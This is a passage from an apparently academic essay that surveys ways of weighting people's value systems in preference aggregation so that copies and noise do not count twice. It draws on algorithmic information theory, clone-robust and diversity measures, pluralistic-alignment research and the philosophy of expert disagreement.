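where L(H) is the length of the model in bits and P(x | H) is the probability that the model gives to the data x. The second term is the length of the residue. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) says that, intuitively, a string's meaning lies in the structural part, whose size measures the "meaningful" information. The proposal would then be to give weight to the model and none to the residue.

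Suppose someone gives yes-or-no verdicts on 10,000 moral cases. Of these verdicts, 9,500 follow from principles that take 2,000 bits to state, and the other 500 are exceptions without any pattern. Specifying which cases are exceptions takes about 2,860 bits, for a total of 4,860, about half as many as a plain list of verdicts. This person gets a weight of 2,000. Someone who tosses a coin for every case gets a weight of almost zero, because the best model is "any list of 10,000 verdicts", which takes only a few bits to state, and the whole list is residue.

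We can't tell from the code whether the 500 exceptions are mistakes or cases in which a conscientious judge noticed something that the principles leave out. Some philosophers hold that good moral judgement doesn't follow general principles at all, and the verdicts of a person who judged well in that way could look just like coin tosses.

### Sophistication and effective complexity

The mathematical version of this idea allows every computable model. The sophistication of a string x is the description length of the simplest set S in which x looks like a random member. Formally, S has to satisfy

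K(x | S) > log₂ |S| − c,

where |S| is the number of strings in S and c is a small allowance. The term log₂ |S| is the number of bits needed to pick out a member of S by its position in a list. The condition means that there is no much shorter way to pick out x, so x has no special features beyond its membership in S.

A random string has almost no sophistication, because it is a typical member of the set of all strings of its length. The string HTHTHT… has almost none either, since a short program can describe a set that contains only that string. Ideally, a rich tradition with thousands of distinctions that fit together in complicated ways would score high.

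Padding a value system with random preferences also fails, at least in theory. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) presents a theorem about a string's structure profile, which records how well models of each complexity fit the string. Adding independent random noise y to a string x leaves the profile unchanged, apart from errors that grow with the logarithms of the lengths of x and y. Ten thousand random preferences would therefore give one of Dr. Evil's copies almost no additional structure.

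The measure also gives rich traditions almost nothing. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, argues that this is true of every string we could find in nature. The reason is that a simple set can be built to contain nearly any such string. Suppose the shortest program for some scripture is k bits long, and we run all programs of up to k bits side by side, listing their outputs in order of appearance. If 2ʲ is the largest power of two no greater than the length of the finished list, the first 2ʲ strings make up more than half of it, and they include the scripture unless it appears late. This set is simple because a program needs only the numbers k and j to produce it. Specifying the scripture's position in the set takes j bits, which is nearly as many as k. The scripture therefore counts as a random member of a simple set, and the measure treats everything distinctive about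 it as residue, encoded in its position number.

This result can fail for strings that appear very late on the list. Their short programs run for an astronomically long time, and the strings contain a lot of information about which programs eventually halt. Epstein relies on a postulate from the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which implies that no such string exists in the physical world. Vereshchagin and Shen treat the existence of such strings in the physical world as a philosophical question. Even if some tradition were an exception, its score would have little to do with morality. *On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (2009) proves that the supposedly meaningful part of a string can be used to solve the halting problem for all strings up to a certain length.

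Finzi and colleagues explain that, in any given formal system, we can't prove that a particular string's sophistication score exceeds a certain limit, which for typical machines is often no more than a few thousand bits. The score also depends on the allowance c, and *m-sophistication* (2010) describes it as unstable when c changes.

Using functions or probability distributions as models instead of sets makes little difference, since *Meaningful Information* reports that the results carry over apart from logarithmic errors. Epstein concludes that separating a model from noise requires "substantial limitations" on the models and how we encode them. Vereshchagin and Shen describe one restricted family in which each model fixes some bits of the string and leaves the others free. On a questionnaire, such a model could express "always answer no to the questions about theft" but not "give the same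 answer about strangers as about friends", because the second rule links two answers without fixing either. The choice of model family therefore affects which moral patterns are separated from noise, and this family would count an impartial person's consistency as noise.

Effective complexity, which the physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed in 1996, makes this choice more explicit. It is the length of a concise description of an object's regularities, leaving out its random features. A random string scores close to zero. A rich tradition can score highly if the chosen regularities include its duties and the reasons for them, but they could also include the layout of its temples. If any computable regularity may count, the measure has the same problem as sophistication.

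### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett took a different approach and measured how much work it takes to produce an object from a short description. Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, defines the logical depth of x at significance level s as

Dₛ(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s}.

Here T(p) is the running time of a program p on the machine U, and p* is the shortest program that outputs p. So depth is the running time of the fastest program for x that can't itself be shortened by s bits or more. Any faster program for x requires at least s bits of what Bennett calls ad hoc assumptions.

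Random strings are shallow because the best way to produce one is to print it from a verbatim copy, which is quick. Repetitive strings are also shallow, as are strings that alternate zeros with random bits. A tradition could be deep if it developed from a few principles through centuries of disputes and no shortcut led to the same result. Moshe Koppel, who introduced sophistication, wrote that depth can be thought of as a measure of an object's "evolvedness". Evolvedness is closer than a bit count to what people admire in an old legal tradition.

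But long histories don't always produce deep results. Someone might choose the date of a festival by drawing lots, and the quickest explanation of that date is to state it. Depth is also measured in units of time, so turning it into a weight requires choosing a machine, a value of s, and a rate for converting running time into influence.

Dr. Evil could manufacture depth through pointless computation, by making each copy's preferences depend on a different stretch of a number whose digits are extremely slow to calculate. The copies would be no wiser as a result.

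### Brown and Ventura's invented ethical codes

Brown and Ventura (2022), in *Ethics, Aesthetics and Computational Creativity*, ask how a computer that invents ethical systems and legal codes could judge its inventions, which is closer to this subject than most work on complexity. They adopt a framework from Mondol and Brown that measures the novelty of a code s by K(s | T), where T is a set of existing codes, and its value by logical depth. They don't test these measures on real codes. The paper concerns the quality of the codes rather than how much say their supporters should have, but most of its objections apply to both.

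Brown and Ventura note that description length by itself has no correlation with usefulness. Depth is also flawed, partly because charlatans can fake it. A program might run for an enormous number of useless steps and then quickly print a trivial code. The code would appear deep to anyone who didn't know about the shortcut, and no general method can find such shortcuts. Honest people can also waste effort on elaborate rules for situations that never arise. Such rules may be truly deep but useless, and Brown and Ventura compare them to theological reasoning about how many angels can dance on the head of a pin.

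Their most serious example is a system that decides disputes about enslaved people and learns from laws and cases that assume slavery is legitimate. It might compress these elegantly, work unlike any existing system and reason subtly about whom to free, so it could score well on novelty and depth without ever questioning slavery. A measure of structure can't correct this, because a cruel system can have as much structure as a humane one.

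They also imagine two codes for property disputes that always produce opposite verdicts. The two are almost equally complex, because a short program can turn either into the other by swapping the winner and the loser. They don't discuss an odd consequence this has for novelty weighting. Suppose everyone in a society gives the same answers to a thousand yes-or-no questions. A dissenter who gives all the opposite answers has a novelty of only a few bits, since "reverse everything" is a short instruction. A person who answers by tossing coins has a novelty of about a thousand bits, despite agreeing with the majority on about half the questions.

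Brown and Ventura suggest requiring new codes to be consistent with existing decisions. This requirement would rule out the reversed property code, but they recognise that it also works against novelty. They still think compression has a role, because a good code should summarise many cases briefly and settle ordinary disputes quickly. Other standards, such as fairness, would have to limit which codes are eligible. In an aggregation procedure, somebody would have to choose those standards before calculating anyone's weight, and people with different value systems would choose differently.

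### Structure for an observer with limited computing power

Sophistication fails partly because it allows programs to run for as long as they like. Finzi and colleagues set a time limit T. Among all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X within that limit, they choose the one that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)],

where |P| is the program's length and E is the average over the possible data. The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures whatever still looks random.

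Random data have almost no epiplexity, because a very short program can assign equal probability to every string. Finzi and colleagues prove that the output of a secure pseudorandom generator also has almost none, and that nearly all of its information counts as entropy for any reasonably fast observer. Dr. Evil therefore gains almost no epiplexity from the easiest kind of padding, which is random or pseudorandom data.

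Unlike sophistication, epiplexity can be estimated in practice. One way is to train a neural network on the data and plot its error in predicting each new piece before training on it. The area between this curve and the network's final error roughly measures how much the network has learned. The area is small for random data, because the error never falls, and for very simple data, because the error falls at once. It is large for richly structured data, because the network keeps improving for a long time.

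Finzi and colleagues compared web text, chess games and small images, using networks of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the most epiplexity and images had the least, with over 99% of the information in the images counting as random. A large body of religious commentary or case law would presumably score well too, since a network could keep learning its recurring distinctions. But a few pages stating one person's values are too little for a network to learn much from, so most individuals would get almost no weight.

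The measure also gives more weight to traditions with more text. In Finzi and colleagues' formula for very large computing budgets, epiplexity grows in proportion to D^(1−β), where D is the amount of data and β is a constant that depends on the kind of data. If β were 0.3, a tradition with twice as much text of the same kind would get about 62% more weight.

Structure can also be easy to produce. Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch between two states according to a fixed rule. Each rule takes only eight bits to specify. Rule 15 produced simple patterns with little epiplexity or entropy, rule 30 produced what looked like pure noise, and rule 54 produced a mixture with a great deal of epiplexity. So Dr. Evil could replace random preferences with preferences that follow some complicated but pointless rule. If all the copies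 used the same rule, measuring each copy's structure given the others would remove most of the gain, so he would need many different rules.

The results depend on the time limit. More computing power usually reveals more structure, but in one experiment with rule 54 the measured epiplexity rose and then fell abruptly. With enough power, the best network had probably learned to simulate the short rule itself and no longer needed the many regularities that weaker networks relied on. The results also depend on the order of the data. Chess games had more epiplexity when the final position came before the moves rather than after. By analogy, the weight a person gets might depend on whether they list their verdicts or their principles first.

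Measuring novelty would require the conditional version, which is the length of the best program for predicting one value system when the others are available as input. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) points out that existing estimates of epiplexity don't provide a signal for each batch of data that takes little compute. Weighting a million people separately would therefore take a great deal of compute. The chain rule also fails under a time limit, so the total of the weights can depend on the order in which people are considered.

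Publishing a short program that generates the data can eliminate most of the data's conditional epiplexity. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) describes a program that simulates market crashes. A learner who sees only the resulting prices may have to discover how panics spread, but the epiplexity can fall sharply if the learner gets the program's code. Similarly, a community's elaborate customs might lose most of their score if someone wrote down a compact set of rules that generated them.

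Even a perfect estimate of epiplexity would not resolve the problem in Brown and Ventura's slavery example. Finzi and colleagues say that epiplexity measures the amount of structure "irrespective of its content", and that the structure may or may not be relevant to a given task.

### Novelty that lasts

Another way to detect noise is to wait and see whether anyone takes it up. Barron and colleagues (2017), in *Individuals, Institutions, and Innovation in the Debates of the French Revolution*, did this with 44,913 speeches from the Revolution's first parliament, about 4.8 million words in all. They used a statistical model to describe each speech as a mixture of 100 topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together. They then measured how surprising each speech's mixture was, given the mixture in another speech. If topic i makes up a share pᵢ of the first speech and qᵢ of the other,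 the surprise is

Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/qᵢ).

A speech's novelty is its average surprise relative to the speeches just before it, and its transience is its average surprise relative to those just after it. Its resonance is its novelty minus its transience. Suppose earlier speeches are 90% about taxes and 10% about the church, and a new speech is half about each. Its novelty is 0.74 bits. If the next speeches go back to 90% and 10%, its transience is also 0.74 bits and its resonance is zero. If they move to 60% and 40%, its transience is 0.03 bits and its resonance is 0.71 bits.

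Highly novel speeches tended to be highly transient, so much of what was new disappeared quickly. Still, the parliament as a whole was biased towards adopting new patterns. Speakers on the left, such as Robespierre, introduced more of them, while those on the right, such as the Abbé Maury, often preserved old ones.

A weight based on resonance would give almost nothing to random preferences, because nobody would take them up, and a lot to a tradition that changed how others thought. But resonance measures which topics people discuss, not which side they take, so a proposal that everyone spent the next day denouncing could score highly. Low resonance doesn't always mean failure, either. Committees gained power during the parliament and brought in new business that the deputies often passed with little debate before moving on, so a proposal could become law and leave hardly any trace in later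 speeches.

Resonance also brings back the problem of copies. If Dr. Evil makes an eccentric speech and a trillion copies of him repeat it, the speech will have enormous resonance. The ideas of a small community that nobody listens to will have none, however good they are.

### Agreement as evidence against noise

Agreement can help rule out noise, and waiting for others to take up an idea is one way to use it. If two people who have had no contact hold the same 40 bits of unusual content, coincidence is a poor explanation, because two random strings of that length match only about once in a trillion times. Something must have led both people to it, such as a common human nature, a similar problem or a good argument. Content that only one person holds lacks this support and could be either insight or noise.

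Novelty weighting favors content that only one person holds, which no one else's agreement can support. If B and B2 in the four-person example reached their shared 40 bits independently, their agreement is strong evidence that those bits aren't noise. But leave-one-out gives those bits no weight, and both leave-one-out and the Shapley rule give D full credit for 300 random bits.

A possible compromise is to count content once, but only if at least m people hold it. With m = 2, the common core and the 40 bits would count, and D's random bits would not. But A's 20 bits would also stop counting, even if they were the most thoughtful part of anyone's value system. Dr. Evil could get around the rule by giving each set of random preferences to two copies instead of one. This would halve the number of different sets, but he could double their length to 20,000 bits and have 10¹⁶ bits again. With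 a larger m, he would need more copies of each set, but the rule would also exclude more small communities. Even with m = 2, the first person in a society to object to slavery would get no weight for that objection until someone else agreed.

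## Other ways to stop duplicates from counting twice

The original worry was only that someone could multiply their vote by copying themselves, but novelty weighting measures everything in a value system, so it also rewards noise. Several rules, mostly from work on voting, ecology or machine learning, limit the influence of copies without measuring description lengths. The applications to value systems below are illustrations, and their calculations don't come from any published source.

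### Splitting a vote among copies

One suggestion from forum discussions of uploads is to conserve votes. Everyone alive today would have one vote, and anyone who copied themselves would split their vote with the copy. A trillion copies of Dr. Evil would share one vote. Giving each copy different random preferences wouldn't gain him more votes, because the rule depends on where a mind came from, not on what it contains.

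For the same reason, the rule can distinguish Dr. Evil's archive from a real majority, which no rule based on content alone can do. A million Methodists have a lot in common, but they didn't copy one another, so each keeps a full vote. Two people who are almost identical by coincidence also keep a vote each.

The rule requires a reliable record of who copied whom, and Dr. Evil would try not to leave one. He could also write new minds from scratch that share his goals and claim that they are nobody's copies. Even if a copy had lived its own life for fifty years and now disagreed with the original about everything, the rule would still give it only half a vote. It could get a full vote once the two had diverged far enough, but that requires a measure of similarity after all, and Dr. Evil could pass any fixed test by changing his copies in ways he doesn't care about.

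It is also unclear whether raising a child counts as copying. Children tend to share their parents' politics, and especially their religion, yet they get a full vote at eighteen. Extending the rule to children would stop high birth rates from adding to a group's weight, but it would treat individuals very unequally. Suppose two couples have two votes each to leave to their children, and one couple has one child while the other has six. The only child would inherit two votes, and each of the six siblings would inherit a third of a vote.

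### Dividing up a space of value systems

Other rules measure similarity by distance instead of with a compressor. They start with every value system placed in a space where similar ones are close together. A survey can provide this space, with each question as a dimension and each answer as a coordinate.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) uses a space like this to deal with near-duplicate options, not near-duplicate voters. Developers often train language models by asking people which of two answers they prefer and fitting a score to their choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard method ranks an answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives are in the pool, and a language model may fill the pool with paraphrases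 of one answer.

Procaccia's group weights each answer by the share of the space that is closer to it than to any other answer (its Voronoi cell). In their example, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the answers at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding an answer at (0.9, 1), a near-duplicate of the one at (1, 1), lowers the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The two near-duplicates together get 0.42, not much more than the 0.375 that the original had alone.

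They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, using a language model in place of human judges. Under the standard method, adding near-duplicates shifted the highest average score from romance to art. With the weights, the scores hardly changed.

The newcomer gets 0.395 of the pair's 0.42, and the original gets only 0.025. This does little harm when the duplicates are options, because two nearly identical answers should get nearly the same score anyway. But if they are voters, an impostor could take over almost all of someone's weight by agreeing with them on everything except the question they care about most. If three people stand at 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, the one in the middle gets 1% and the other two get 49.5% each. An attacker could therefore nearly silence an opponent by surrounding them with a few slightly different imitations.

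Voronoi weights also favour outliers. Suppose a scale runs from 0 to 100. Ninety-nine people hold positions between 0 and 10, with one of them at 10, and the hundredth person is at 100. The hundredth person is the closest to every point above 55, so they get 45% of the weight. If the scale ran to 200, that person would get 72.5% without anyone changing their views.

### Berriaud and Wattenhofer's clone-robust weights

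Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticise Voronoi weights for dividing weight unevenly between near-duplicates and for depending on where the space ends. Their main application is to benchmarks that combine many tests of an AI model. Each test counts as a vote on which model is best, and several tests may measure nearly the same skill. They also mention the questions in voting advice applications. Clone-robust weights could keep religious observance from dominating the questionnaire with fifty questions about it, if someone could say how similar two questions are.

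Their weights add up to 1 and satisfy five conditions:

- Every member of the set gets some weight.
- Two members get equal weight if one can rearrange the set so that one takes the other's place and all the distances stay the same.
- Members that are very close together get nearly equal weights.
- Moving every member slightly changes the weights only slightly.
- Adding a near-copy of one member hardly changes the weights of members far away from it.

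Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that the conditions above conflict with another natural one, that a member and its near-copies should together get almost exactly the weight the member would have had alone. Two points, o and u, at distance 1 each get 1/2 by symmetry. If we add a point v very close to u, with u and v equally far from o, then u and v share the 1/2 and get 1/4 each. If we then replace v with two points that are much closer still to each other, those two share v's 1/4 and get 1/8 each. So u has twice the weight of either of them, though all three are in practically the same place.

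If those three points formed a tiny equilateral triangle instead, symmetry would give them 1/6 each, so a very small rearrangement would change the weights substantially. Vote-splitting by ancestry also produces 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 when someone with half the votes makes a copy and the copy then copies itself, but there the record of who copied whom at least explains the difference.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore settle for the weaker condition about distant members, and they construct weights that satisfy all five conditions in ordinary Euclidean space. They choose a radius r and draw a ball of that radius around each member. Every point of space inside at least one ball has one vote, which it splits equally among the members whose balls contain it. The weight of x is its share of all these votes,

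g(x) = (1/V) ∫ 1/n(z) dz,

where V is the volume that the balls cover together, n(z) is the number of balls that contain the point z, and the integral runs over the ball around x.

If two people are far apart on a line and r is 1, each has half the weight. If a third person joins 0.2 away from one of them, the two who are close together get 26% each and the distant person gets 48%.

This is the Shapley calculation from the block model, with volumes of space in place of bits, so the gain from copying is limited in the same way. If Dr. Evil and one other person are at distance 1 on the line, each has half the weight. As Dr. Evil adds exact copies of himself, their combined share of the overlap between his ball and the other person's approaches all of it, and their combined weight approaches two thirds. He gains weight only from people within 2r of him.

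Near-copies can count for much more when there are many dimensions. In 200 dimensions, two balls whose centres are half a radius apart share less than 0.2% of their volume, so two people that close together on a 200-question survey would count as almost completely separate. Dr. Evil could scatter his copies by giving them random answers to questions he doesn't care about, and nearly every copy would count in full.

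The radius is another choice. If it is very small, all distinct value systems count as unrelated, and if it is very large, they all count as the same. In both cases, people at different positions get nearly equal weights, as they would under headcount weighting.

The most important choice is the distance, which Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave to the user. Some natural distances don't work with their construction. For example, it breaks the symmetry condition with the city-block distance, which adds up the differences on all the questions. Halpern and colleagues say the Voronoi method moves the burden from detecting duplicates to "specifying when responses count as close". Miller's questionnaires and Goodman's suitcases illustrated the same dependence on chosen features.

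### The effective number of value systems

Ecologists also want to avoid counting near-duplicates twice. In *Entropy, Diversity and Cardinality (Part 1)* (2008), the mathematician Tom Leinster notes that an ecosystem of half snails and half slugs is less diverse than one of half snails and half bats. He and his colleague Christina Cobbold later developed a family of diversity measures that take such similarities into account.

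In one member of the family, diversity is 1 divided by the average similarity of two individuals picked at random. Suppose a community has equal numbers of snails and slugs, and the two species have a similarity of 0.8. Half of all pairs belong to the same species and have a similarity of 1, so the average is 0.9 and the diversity is 1.11. With bats instead of slugs, and a similarity of 0.1, the diversity is 1.82. These figures are effective numbers of species, so two completely different species in equal numbers would score 2.

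A parameter q sets how much rare species count towards diversity. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and diversity*, notes that there are eight species of great ape, but 99.99% of all great apes are human. If similarity is ignored, q = 0 gives a diversity of eight and a high q gives about one. Leinster considers neither view right or wrong. Anyone who weights value systems has a similar choice between counting every outlook equally and weighting each by how many people hold it.

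A closely related equation gives a weight to each member. Let Zᵢⱼ = e^(−dᵢⱼ) be the similarity of i and j, where dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. This is 1 for identical members and close to 0 for very distant ones. Leinster (2010), in *The magnitude of metric spaces*, defines a weighting w by Zw = 1, which means that

Zᵢ₁w₁ + Zᵢ₂w₂ + … + Zᵢₙwₙ = 1

for every member i. In other words, the weights near each member, discounted for distance, must add up to 1, so members in crowded places tend to get less. Leinster calls the sum of the weights the magnitude of the set, and notes that Solow and Polasky had arrived at the same quantity in 1994 as an "effective number of species".

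For two value systems at distance d, the equation is w + e^(−d)w = 1, so each gets

w = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

If two value systems are very far apart, each gets a weight close to 1 and the total is close to 2. As the distance d between them shrinks to zero, each weight approaches one half and the total approaches 1. If a system is copied exactly, the copies share the original's weight and the weights of the other systems don't change. This is because the copies have the same similarities to every system, so only their combined weight appears in the equations.

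The rule gives too little weight to members in the middle. *On the asymptotic magnitude of subsets of Euclidean space* (2009) shows that when the members lie on a line, each weight depends only on the distances to the nearest neighbours. If three members are at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the outer two get 0.52 each and the middle one gets 0.05. All three nearly agree, yet the middle one has about a tenth of the weight of either neighbour, which violates Berriaud and Wattenhofer's condition that near-duplicates get nearly equal weights.

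Weights can even be negative. When the distances satisfy the triangle inequality, this takes at least four members, as Gomi and Tsuji (2026) recall in *On the monotonicity of magnitude functions of negative type finite semimetric spaces*. Suppose a moderate is at distance 0.5 from each of three people, who are at distance 1 from one another. The three each get a weight of 0.62, and the moderate gets −0.13. In Harsanyi's sum, a negative weight would make an outcome count as worse because the moderate wanted it.

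One way to avoid negative weights is to use the shares that maximise diversity. Leinster reports that for any set of species, a single distribution does this for every value of q. In the example with the moderate, it gives each of the other three people a third of the weight and the moderate nothing. Leaving out the species in the middle is reasonable when stocking a zoo, because it adds little variety, but it is much harder to defend giving no weight to a person whose views are a compromise between everyone else's.

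These weights also depend on the unit of distance. Measuring the same distances in smaller units makes the numbers larger, and with small enough units every distinct value system gets a weight close to 1.

### Choosing the attributes that matter

The economists Klaus Nehring and Clemens Puppe start from attributes instead of distances in *A Theory of Diversity* (2002). An attribute is a feature that some of the objects have, such as being a mammal or, for a value system, forbidding usury. Someone gives each attribute A a value λ_A that can't be negative. The diversity of a set S is the total value of the attributes that occur in it,

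v(S) = Σ λ_A,

where the sum runs over every attribute that at least one member of S has. A second member with the same attribute adds nothing.

If we treat the blocks in the four-person example as attributes and use their lengths in bits as the values, v is the joint description length and the total is again 460. But we can also value blocks by something other than length. If we decide that D's 300 random bits are worthless, the total falls to 160. Dividing each attribute equally among its holders, as the Shapley weight does, then gives A, B and B2 45 each and D 25, so D's share of the weight drops from 71% to 16%. If A's 20 bits contain the society's only objection to slavery, we could also raise their value to 200, which would give A 66% of the weight.

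This theory can exclude noise, which compression can't do on its own, and it can recognise a short but important conviction. It can do both because someone has already judged what matters and set the theory's values accordingly. People will disagree about these values, and as with Goertzel's shared measure of distance, the procedure for settling them would need its own protection against copies.

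One can also calculate the values of the attributes from the diversity of every possible set. Any two of the three lists of answers X, Y and Z determine the third. For these lists, the calculation gives each pair a shared attribute worth 100 bits and all three a shared attribute worth −100 bits. The theory rules out negative values, so description lengths don't always correspond to a list of valuable attributes.

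### What work on pluralistic alignment uses

Pluralistic alignment is research on making AI systems reflect disagreement among people instead of averaging their views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveys 70 works from this and neighbouring fields available by 14 October 2026. It distinguishes systems that cover the range of views people hold, systems that follow a perspective the user specifies, and systems that give answers in the same proportions as a population does.

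When a system combines several components, each representing a perspective, its designers have to weight them. Wu and Bodhwani discuss weighting by population, equal weighting, protecting minorities, and improving the outcome for the worst-off group, but not weighting by novelty. They warn that equal weighting depends on how one defines the components, because splitting one perspective in two can increase its influence even if nobody's opinion has changed. Dr. Evil could exploit this by splitting his outlook into many nominal perspectives, without copying himself.

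Systems that aim to cover the range of views come closest to counting each outlook once. Wu and Bodhwani suggest two scores for these systems, and recommend merging paraphrases before counting. Coverage is the proportion of the views people support that the system includes, and validity is the proportion of the system's views that people support. Validity also excludes views that the system made up, but not eccentric views that somebody holds.

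Some methods limit the effect of copies without giving anyone a special weight. *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method by Lera-Leri and colleagues, which finds a consensus by minimising its distances from everyone's value systems. A parameter p sets how much the largest distances matter. Suppose nine people want to spend 20% of a budget on health and one wants to spend 80%. With p = 1, the consensus is 20%. With p = 2, it is the average, 26%. When p is infinite, only the largest distance matters, so the consensus is 50%, halfway between the two. Adding more people who want 20% would not change this. Extreme positions have a lot of influence, though, and if the dissenter asked for 100%, the consensus would rise to 60%.

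Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues propose dropping the single consensus. In their method, people say how far they are willing to move from their own value systems, and groups form around agreements that all their members can accept. In two case studies with survey data, people did substantially better by their own standards than under existing methods. Dr. Evil's copies could form their own group without affecting most other people. This works when each group can live by its own agreement, but if there can be only one outcome, as with the goals of a single superintelligence, someone still has to weight the groups.

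Researchers already measure diversity using distances between value systems. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Alignment*, selected 19 cultures and 223 questions from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about their values. They took each country's most common answer to each question and calculated the distances between countries as a percentage of the largest possible distance. The average for Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand was 44.07. They also had 18 language models answer as members of those five cultures. The most diverse model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 36.12.

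Using the most common answer hides all the disagreement within a country. The measure also picks up noise, as novelty does. Xu and colleagues checked how much diversity came from randomness in the models' answers and got scores between 6.98 and 15.21, so the gap between the models and the human figures is probably larger than it looks.

Their second measure connects all the cultures in a tree with the shortest possible total length and averages the lengths of its links. An exact copy of a culture lowers this average. If three cultures are each 40 points from the others, the average is 40, and adding a copy of one of them reduces it to about 27. The total length would stay at 80, so a version that used the total would ignore exact copies.

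### How the rules compare

Several rules completely stop exact copies from counting twice, without using compression. Near-copies are harder to discount. Ancestry works if the records are good, but the other rules that discount near-copies need someone to decide which differences matter. The table includes headcount and novelty weighting for comparison, and its entries are based on a version of the attribute rule that divides each attribute's value equally among its holders.

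| Rule | Exact copies | Near-copies | Noise | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | Each counts in full | Each counts in full | No effect | A list of people |
| Novelty, leave-one-out | Lose all their weight | Count only for what is unique to each | Counts in full | An encoding and a reference machine |
| Novelty, Shapley | Gain a limited amount | Gain without limit if each adds random bits | Counts in full | An encoding and a reference machine |
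| Voronoi cells | Share one cell | Share a cell, sometimes very unevenly | Can give an outlier a large cell | A distance and the limits of the space |
| Berriaud and Wattenhofer's balls | Gain only from close neighbours | The same if very close, but scattered copies each get a ball | Counts if it affects the distance | A distance and a radius |
| Weighting with Zw = 1 | Share one weight | Add little in total, but single weights can be tiny or negative | Counts if it affects the distance | A distance and its unit |
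| Nehring and Puppe's attributes | Gain a limited amount | Gain more only if their differences have value | Excluded if it has no value | A list of attributes and their values |
| Smallest maximum distance (infinite p) | Gain nothing | Gain almost nothing if very close | Can move the result if it is extreme | A distance |
| Vote-splitting by ancestry | Share one vote | Share one vote if they have the same origin | No effect | A record of who copied whom |

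## Distinctness as a sign of independent moral evidence

The rules so far rest on the assumption that duplicates should count for less. One reason is to stop Dr. Evil from packing a vote, but that doesn't apply to a million Methodists who never tried to. For anyone who thinks moral questions have right answers, a better reason is that a value system is evidence about what is right, much as a thermometer reading is evidence about the temperature. If a million people took their views from one book, consulting all of them adds little evidence to consulting one, just as reading the same thermometer a million times adds little to reading it once.

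Philosophers have worked out this logic in debating how laypeople should treat experts who disagree. Their debate isn't about compression, so the applications to novelty and most of the worked numbers below are illustrations.

### The guru and his followers

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked whether a layperson should side with the larger group of experts. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, and used probabilities to show that their agreement adds no evidence that he is right.

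The strength of evidence for a claim H is the probability of getting that evidence if H is true, divided by the probability of getting it if H is false. Suppose the guru, X, is right about 80% of yes-or-no questions. His belief in H then has a strength of 0.8/0.2 = 4, so someone who thought H as likely as not should now give it odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. If a second person, Y, also believes H, we multiply those odds by

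P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) / P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If Y worked separately and is also right 80% of the time, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another 4, raising them to 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. But a blind follower is certain to agree with the guru whether H is true or false, so each follower's agreement multiplies the odds by 1. They stay at 4 to 1 however many followers there are.

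Even a follower who adopts only 80% of the guru's opinions adds no evidence if they are as likely to adopt his false opinions as his true ones. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Followers can still be reliable. If they copy the guru exactly, they are exactly as reliable as he is, and Thomas Kelly says in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011) that a student who just believes a wise teacher may do better than one who thinks alone. But the student's belief adds no evidence to the teacher's. Kelly also says that the intellectual case for Islam would be no stronger today if Muslim birth rates had been twice as high. His example suggests that birth rates shouldn't change what anyone believes, although a commenter in the Dr. Evil thread worried about their effect on who has the votes.

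Goldman concludes that a small group can outweigh a large one if its members are more reliable and more independent of each other. He wouldn't advise a layperson to trust creationists over evolutionary biologists even if the creationists were more numerous.

### Followers who check what they accept

Real followers are often more critical than the guru's. David Coady, in *When experts disagree* (2006), argued that Goldman's principle isn't true in general. Alves and Posselt describe his example of a weather forecaster in *Desacordo e Deferência a Especialistas*, a Portuguese survey of the debate. The people who trust her may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters, because they know her record, so their trust makes her forecast more credible.

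Alves and Posselt also set out Jennifer Lackey's 2013 argument that an autonomous follower's belief adds support even if it rests entirely on the source's word. An autonomous follower judges how reliable the source is, watches for reasons to doubt it, and compares what it says with what they already believe. Lackey agrees that a follower who accepts everything, like a baby listening to its parents, adds nothing. But she thinks we can explain this without any principle about dependence, because someone so uncritical isn't a rational judge of the question.

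Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), defends the principle with a different test. In his example, you cheat in a logic exam by looking at your friends' answers, and you know that Chad copies from Beth. Barnett asks whether you could have been certain in advance that Chad's answer would match Beth's. If Chad copies blindly, you could, so his answer adds no evidence. But suppose he rechecks her work, catching half of her mistakes and never changing a correct answer. You then couldn't have been certain of a match, and if Beth is right five times out of six, their agreement raises the probability that the answer is right from 83% to 91%. It would be 96% if Chad had worked alone and been as good as Beth.

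Chad might instead check only that Beth is generally good at logic. Barnett grants that Chad's good opinion of Beth then gives you more reason to trust her answer, but you would have that reason even if he had missed the exam through illness. The same reply applies to Coady's forecaster.

A church member who joined as an adult, after studying several religions and rejecting the others, can add evidence that someone who recites a creed learned in childhood doesn't. But both submit the same text, and its novelty is close to zero in both cases. Novelty weighting therefore gives both very little weight, which is correct for the guru's followers but a mistake for Lackey's autonomous followers.

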